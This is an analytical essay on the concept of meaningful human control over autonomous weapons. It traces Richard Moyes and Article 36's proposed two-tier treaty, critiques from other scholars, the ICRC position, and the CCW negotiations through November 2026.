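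Sharkey's concern was partly psychological. Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* summarises a 2018 briefing for UN diplomats in which he contrasted deliberate reasoning with the quick, automatic kind people use for routine tasks. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence, and it often takes over when people work with computers. This is a reason to put the second level above the third, since choosing among several targets should take more thought than approving one.

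The levels describe how a person and a program divide the work, while Moyes's elements concern what the person understands and the conditions in which the weapon operates. The Israeli Harpy NG, for example, can fly over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to destroy. Used this way, it is at level five whether it searches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes or a populated region all day, but Moyes would treat those two uses very differently. Level three likewise covers both an officer who studies each target and one who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

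A weapons reviewer can usually tell which level applies, so Amoroso and Tamburrini combine the levels with conditions on the weapon's task, surroundings and behaviour. Levels one and two would be the default, and states would have to negotiate each exception. A defensive weapon that fires only at incoming objects could operate at level four in a sufficiently structured setting. Level five would be ruled out unless the weapon's search was so short and confined that people had in effect chosen the targets. This would give the concept much of the precision its critics want, but states have struggled to agree even on general terms.

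### Control and the protection of civilians

Crootof supported meaningful human control as an addition to existing law but worried that a strict version could work against that law. She proposed treating the existing rules on protecting civilians as a minimum standard, so that nobody could interpret human control in a way that put soldiers or civilians in more danger.

A commander might be able to destroy a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The bomber keeps a person closer to the attack, but the guided munition may need less explosive force and put fewer people at risk. Crootof expected some autonomous weapons to offer similar benefits. She was mainly criticizing ICRAC's definition, and the example does not count against Moyes because his elements do not require a pilot. The two would disagree, however, if a weapon searching a wide area killed fewer civilians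 than any weapon under closer control. Crootof would accept the weapon if it complied with the law. Moyes has moral objections to automated killing that do not depend on the number of deaths, so a clearer definition would not resolve this disagreement.

Crootof also doubted that human control would solve the problem of accountability. A well-trained operator might make an informed decision to use a thoroughly tested weapon, which then unexpectedly strikes civilians. Investigators would know who was in charge, but there might be nobody to convict, because international criminal law requires a wilful act. She proposed a system of "war torts" that would deter violations and compensate victims without proof of a crime. Her objection limits what Roff and Moyes can claim, because control over each attack helps to identify who should answer for it but does not make that person guilty.

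### Who exercises the control

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof complained in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She studied it in the context of military operations and concluded that it was neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. Armed forces spread targeting decisions among many people, so it is hard to point to one person who has control. In a planned air strike, as Horowitz and Scharre describe it, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may authorise the target long before take-off. The pilot carries out the mission, and sensors and computers find the target and guide the weapon to it.

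Moyes had anticipated part of this objection. In his 2016 paper, he accepted that information for an attack comes from a wider system of people and technology, but insisted that somebody must eventually understand the objective, the weapon and its surroundings well enough to make an informed judgment. That is a reasonable demand for a single strike, but Ekelhof's criticism is stronger in a large campaign, where one officer may have to rely on other people's investigations when approving targets.

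A post on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy blog, which followed a 2018 roundtable in Melbourne, takes the idea of distributed control much further. It argues that a weapon's software is itself a means of human control because people write it, and that an army using an autonomous weapon replaces a decision made during the attack with a process people specified earlier, rather than handing the decision to a machine. On this view, control is meaningful if human and technical measures together keep the operation within the law and the commander's intentions, even with nobody supervising.

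The argument usefully corrects talk of machines "deciding" to kill, which Moyes also rejects, but it does not answer his point that programmers cannot make the law's judgments beforehand. The author also concedes that operators might make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave individual targets to the software, which is very close to what Moyes fears. When a reader asked how programmers could control a weapon that goes on learning, the author replied that developers would have to constrain in advance what it could learn. The blog does not represent the position of the ICRC, which says that existing law "does not provide all the answers" and wants new binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

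### Approving targets that software proposes

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for a person, who then decides whether to attack. It falls outside Article 36's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still determines where and when to apply force. But the reasoning behind meaningful human control applies to it directly, both Article 36's demand that operators know why an object was flagged as a target and Moyes's point about the fire button. His limits on area and duration help less because a person approves each target, so control depends mainly on what that person knows and how much time they have.

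Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, doubts that people in this position can exercise real moral control. Her examples include Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find and track potential targets in drone footage, and ATLAS, a US Army project for ground vehicles. ATLAS was meant to let crews acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than by hand. It gives the operator a list of "objects of interest", and the army stresses that a person decides whether to fire.

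She identifies three obstacles. People tend to trust a computer's recommendation and stop looking for evidence against it, which is known as automation bias. They often cannot tell how the software reached its result. One image classifier, for example, distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. The systems are also designed for speed, which leaves people less time to question the results.

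Schwarz's evidence supports Moyes's view that human approval can be empty, but it also casts doubt on his solution. If operators cannot resist the computer's advice, giving them more information will not put them in control. However, the studies she cites show only that people tend to follow such advice, especially under time pressure. Faster software might help if it shortened the search and left the operator more time to think, but it makes matters worse if commanders use the time saved to attack more targets.

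Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not ensure control as AI identifies and recommends more targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were giving a warning, not measuring how often operators approve bad targets. The Senate's draft would require records of target selection, which would help investigators after a strike. Article 36's requirement is harder to meet because the operator would need to understand why a target was selected before approving it.

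### Use in AI ethics

Philosophers have since applied the concept to other machines, including self-driving cars. The best-known account is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft University of Technology. They set two conditions. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

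A fatal Tesla crash in 2016, which Schwarz discusses, can illustrate both conditions. Tracking failed because the car's software did not recognise the white side of a trailer against a bright sky, so the car did not respond to a fact that mattered to everyone involved. The driver was supposed to supervise but had relied on the car and become distracted. Whether tracing also failed depends on how well the driver, or somebody at the manufacturer, understood that the system could make this mistake and that drivers would stop paying attention.

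The two conditions apply to many more machines than Moyes's version, which depends on the legal idea of an attack. They are also easier for a defender of autonomous weapons to accept, because neither requires the new human judgment for each attack that Moyes regards as essential. A well-designed weapon might satisfy tracking without any human action after launch, and an engineer or a distant commander might satisfy tracing.

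## The treaty Moyes proposes and what the UN talks have done with it

In 2019 Moyes began turning meaningful human control into draft rules. That March he spoke to the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body in which states discuss autonomous weapons. In his statement (Article 36, 2019), he admitted to "a feeling of uneasiness" about turning people into sensor data so that a weapon could target them. He also wanted commanders to understand a weapon's target profiles, and he wanted those profiles to stay fixed once the weapon is in use. He wanted limits, too, on how long and over what area the weapon operates. These points became the core of the treaty he proposes.

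### A scope that does not wait for a definition of autonomy

States had by then talked for five years without agreeing on which weapons to discuss. Some wanted to deal only with very complex future systems. Germany, for example, had proposed a definition limited to weapons that reason about a changing situation without pre-defined goals. Others wanted to include weapons already in service. In *Target profiles*, an August 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, Moyes suggested that some states feared a wide definition because a later treaty might then cover weapons they owned.

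Moyes started from what all the competing definitions had in common, a weapon whose sensors determine where and when it applies force. With most artillery, by contrast, a commander chooses where and when the shell will land. His scope includes landmines, naval mines, certain guided missiles and missile defences, since they strike a type of target wherever their sensors detect it. With this starting point, states could begin writing rules without first settling "what is autonomy?", as Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* put it.

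Moyes proposed to ban only part of what his treaty would cover. A wide scope is easier to accept if most of what falls within it stays legal, but governments may still hesitate. ICRC (2026) recounts that states first restricted landmines and later banned anti-personnel mines altogether. Campaigners cite this as a success, but a defence ministry could reasonably wonder whether its regulated weapons would later be banned too.

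### How a target profile catches the wrong things

The designers of a weapon of this kind choose characteristics that its sensors can detect, such as weight, heat, sound or a radar signature, to represent targets such as soldiers or tanks. The weapon then attacks whatever matches them. Moyes's simplest example is the mine. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, so enemy soldiers can set it off, but so can civilians, animals and vehicles. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kilograms, which excludes most people but still includes civilian vehicles such as a farmer's truck.

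Designers can narrow a profile, but a very narrow one may miss real targets whose signature doesn't quite match. A cruder profile needs tighter control over where the weapon operates.

Moyes also considered a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, used by a commander who wants to destroy armoured vehicles. As an invented example, suppose it carries one warhead and is equally likely to hit any vehicle in the area. With 4 armoured vehicles and 16 civilian cars present, the chance of hitting a military target is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent. With 36 cars, the chance falls to 10 per cent, even though the weapon works as designed in both cases. Moyes concluded that commanders cannot weigh civilian harm against military gain unless they know everything that fits the weapon's target profile, including things they don't intend to attack. He added that it would be wrong to test such a weapon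 only on armoured vehicles and then tell a commander that it targets only those.

Machine learning makes this harder because trained software may mistake an object for a target even when the two look nothing alike to a person. The commander then doesn't know which objects in the area the software is likely to mistake for targets.

Existing law does not settle how far a profile can substitute for a specific target. SIPRI (2023) reports disagreement over whether a whole class of targets can count as the "specific military objective" at which each attack must be directed.

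### Prohibitions and duties

In a policy note that Article 36 published in November 2019, Moyes arranged his rules in what diplomats now call a two-tier structure. It bans some autonomous weapon systems and sets binding conditions on the use of the rest. The shortest version is in Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General that names no author:

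- States would ban autonomous weapon systems that directly target people.
- Users of other systems would have to understand them sufficiently, including what triggers them. They would also have to evaluate the place of use and limit duration and area enough to apply existing law.
- States would ban any system that nobody can use in accordance with those duties.

Under these rules a weapon is illegal if its users cannot understand or contain it, whatever technology it uses. Moyes told the Lords committee in 2023 that a treaty should avoid naming specific forms of AI, because technology will keep changing. This makes the rules somewhat less precise. His 2019 note would have banned profiles built by machine learning if commanders did not know what characteristics would trigger an attack. Under the 2024 submission, states would decide later whether a particular machine-learned profile of a tank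 is acceptable. Its duties also rely on the word "sufficiently", which is no more exact than "meaningful". But "sufficiently" applies to a narrower question, and a weapons reviewer could at least test whether operators can say what will set off their weapon.

*Target profiles* also included the option of requiring users to limit the number of strikes and the explosive power of each, and to make their legal judgment close enough to the attack for it to remain relevant. Another option was for states to ban the use of a weapon where military and civilian objects that fit its profile are mixed together. Moyes thought any numerical limit on force might be arbitrary and preferred to start with general principles.

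His examples to the Lords fit this structure, though one is difficult to classify. Missile defence would stay legal under the duties because, according to the 2024 submission, its operators know what triggers it, control where and for how long it runs, and aim it at weapons. The ban on targeting people would cover the Korean sentry guns in their autonomous mode. The ban on uncontrollable systems would cover weapons that go on learning their target profiles after activation, although he was not sure that any existing weapon was straightforwardly uncontrollable. The difficult case is the HAROP loitering munition, which he placed "on the boundaries" of what he considered acceptable. Whether a particular use of it was legal would depend on the limits its users set.

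### The case for banning weapons that target people

Moyes (2021) argued for this ban on moral grounds and as a precaution in *International law and safeguarding human control*, a talk to a conference hosted by Austria. He does not claim that existing law requires it. A weapon that targets people treats them as sources of sensor data, which he considers dehumanising for soldiers as well as civilians. Stop Killer Robots calls this digital dehumanisation. He compared the ban with the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing. He accepted that this law creates no duties about weapons, so the comparison shows only that governments have already seen a need to protect people from automated decisions.

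An obvious objection is that such weapons could protect troops, since a gun that guards a border by itself keeps soldiers out of the enemy's range. Moyes responds by again comparing the weapons to anti-personnel mines, which most states have given up despite their military usefulness.

Another objection is that better technology could tell civilians from combatants. In 2023, Lord Sarfraz asked Moyes whether AI might produce a smarter and safer landmine. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Moyes replied that states negotiating the mine ban had rejected proposals to make mines acceptable by adding technology. He also said that a person's legal status depends on context, not physical characteristics. Even someone carrying a gun is not automatically a lawful target. In *Targeting people*, a companion paper for Article 36, Brehm (2019) pointed out that attackers must also spare anyone who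 is unconscious, wounded or clearly trying to surrender.

Bias adds to the danger, because software trained to recognise combatants may classify people by age, sex or skin colour instead of by what they are doing. Moyes gave the example of American drone strikes, after which men of roughly fighting age near the target might be counted as military casualties.

An army could avoid having to tell civilians from soldiers by using such weapons only where there are no civilians. Moyes objected that this would burden civilians and still endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers.

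Some proponents suggest the reverse, a weapon that holds its fire when it detects an ambulance or another protected object. Moyes was wary of this too. The law requires attackers to presume that people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, but such a weapon would spare only what it recognised. An ambulance with a dirty or hidden emblem might get no protection, and commanders might launch more attacks because they trusted the safeguard. He proposed that commanders assess the risk to civilians as if the safeguard did not exist. This is a sensible compromise because designers could add the feature, but nobody could use it to justify a riskier attack.

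His practical arguments show that a machine would make serious mistakes about people, but not that it would make more than soldiers do, since soldiers also misjudge who is a threat and have prejudices. The case for a complete ban therefore depends mostly on the moral argument and on his view that it is safer to ban these weapons before armies adopt them.

### The Red Cross position

The ICRC called for new binding rules in May 2021. Its president at the time, Peter Maurer, said in a speech published by ICRC that they should both clarify existing law and add to it. The recommendations in ICRC (2021) follow the same structure as Moyes's 2019 note:

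| Subject | Moyes and Article 36 | ICRC |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontrollable weapons | Ban systems that users cannot sufficiently understand or limit | Ban systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| Weapons that target people | Ban | Ban |
| Types of target | Possible ban on use where civilian and military objects that fit the profile are mixed | Limits, for example to objects that are military by nature |
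| Area and duration | Limit both so that commanders can make legal judgments about an attack | Limit both, and the scale of use, for the same purpose |
| Place of use | Users must evaluate it; keeping civilians out is a further option, with risks | Limits, for example to places without civilians |
| Supervision | A way to switch the weapon off helps, but is not a solution in itself | Effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation |

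The ICRC is more specific than Moyes about targets, places and supervision. Moyes puts more emphasis on what the user knows, and makes understanding the weapon a separate duty. They also differ on the law. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" how anyone could lawfully use weapons that target people, while Moyes presents a ban on such weapons as a new rule.

Moyes published his structure 18 months before the ICRC announced its position, but that does not prove the ICRC took it from him. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* welcomed the ICRC's position as "a significant development". Paul Scharre told Defense One (2021) that the position incorporated the perspectives of advocacy groups and that many states were likely to take their cues from it. The ICRC's support probably did more to win over governments than an NGO's policy note could have.

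### From the rolling text to the 2026 report

In 2023 the CCW's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. From 2024 onwards, the Dutch chair revised a draft known as the rolling text. Article 36 sent delegations line-by-line comments on an early version and named Elizabeth Minor and Moyes as the contacts.

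Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomed the draft's broad description of autonomous weapons and its limits on duration, area and number of attacks. It objected to the word "lethal" because killing is an effect of a weapon, not a characteristic of it. Its main complaint was that the draft did not ban systems that target people. The draft asked states to look for bias in their data, which Article 36 thought was too weak a protection for people whom biased software might kill. Article 36 also predicted that states would weaken the text, would probably fail to agree on it, and would not conclude a binding treaty in the CCW.

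States weakened the draft in some respects. The July 2024 version prohibited systems that operate "without appropriate control or human judgement" and listed measures that states "must" take. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), has no such prohibition. It describes "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as necessary for complying with the law, and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. The list includes most of what Moyes wants, including limits on targets, duration and area, and a safeguard against weapons that significantly change their own mission through machine learning. But he wants these measures to be obligations, and the draft only recommends them.

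The December draft prohibits using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. This is close to Moyes's proposed ban on uncontrollable systems, but it relies on existing law for the standard. He had criticised that practice in 2021, when he told diplomats that "you cannot progressively develop the law by just repeating the law".

The December draft does not contain the word "meaningful" and uses the British adjective instead. At the group's last session, NGOs held a side event with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title (UNODA, 2026).

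At that session Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the draft's paragraph on human control and judgment. The paragraph covered a responsible chain of command, operational limits, human control over changes to targets, and the ability to deactivate the weapon, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Docherty also wanted a ban on targeting people, but said it could wait for negotiations. The December draft had come closest to such a ban by recommending that states restrict autonomous weapons to "military objects".

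The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so Article 36 had been too pessimistic about the chances of agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. The demand for a ban on targeting people is still unmet. On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on states to revisit the proposal.

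The report's description of an autonomous weapon is broad, as Moyes wanted, but differs from his. It covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, "in a way that results in loss of life". Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), warned that the word "capable" might bring in any sensor or computer that could contribute to an attack. Article 36 classifies equipment by how people use it, so an armed drone counts only while a computer directs it to a target. On a literal reading of the report, a drone that either a person or a computer can direct would always count.

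### The decisions of October and November 2026

More states were now ready to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later the number was over 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. No state has a veto there, but voting for a resolution does not commit a state to a treaty.

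The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva the following month. Earlier in the year, Moyes and Guyot had written in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* that it was vital for states to use the conference to move to negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed doing so. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The United States had suggested a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the talks ended after four in the morning on 21 November.

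States agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The decision goes further than the group's previous task, which was only to agree on elements, but the states that opposed binding rules can still block them in 2028.

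Britain has not called for a treaty either. At the UN talks in March 2019 it argued that new technology could reduce civilian harm in cities by making weapons more precise and less powerful. Moyes replied in *Target profiles* that this might be true, but states had set no clear limit on the explosive force such weapons could use in populated areas. In 2023 he told the Lords that Britain's response to a planned General Assembly resolution would test whether it wanted to lead or to keep the subject in "a rather stifled pool in Geneva". Another witness, the former army officer Paddy Walker, said that Russia was deciding the scope and pace of the Geneva talks, and recommended moving negotiations to the General Assembly.

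Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW. Article 36 asked for one in its May 2024 submission. It wanted negotiations that were open to every state and that no single country could block, although it thought the CCW could still play an important role.
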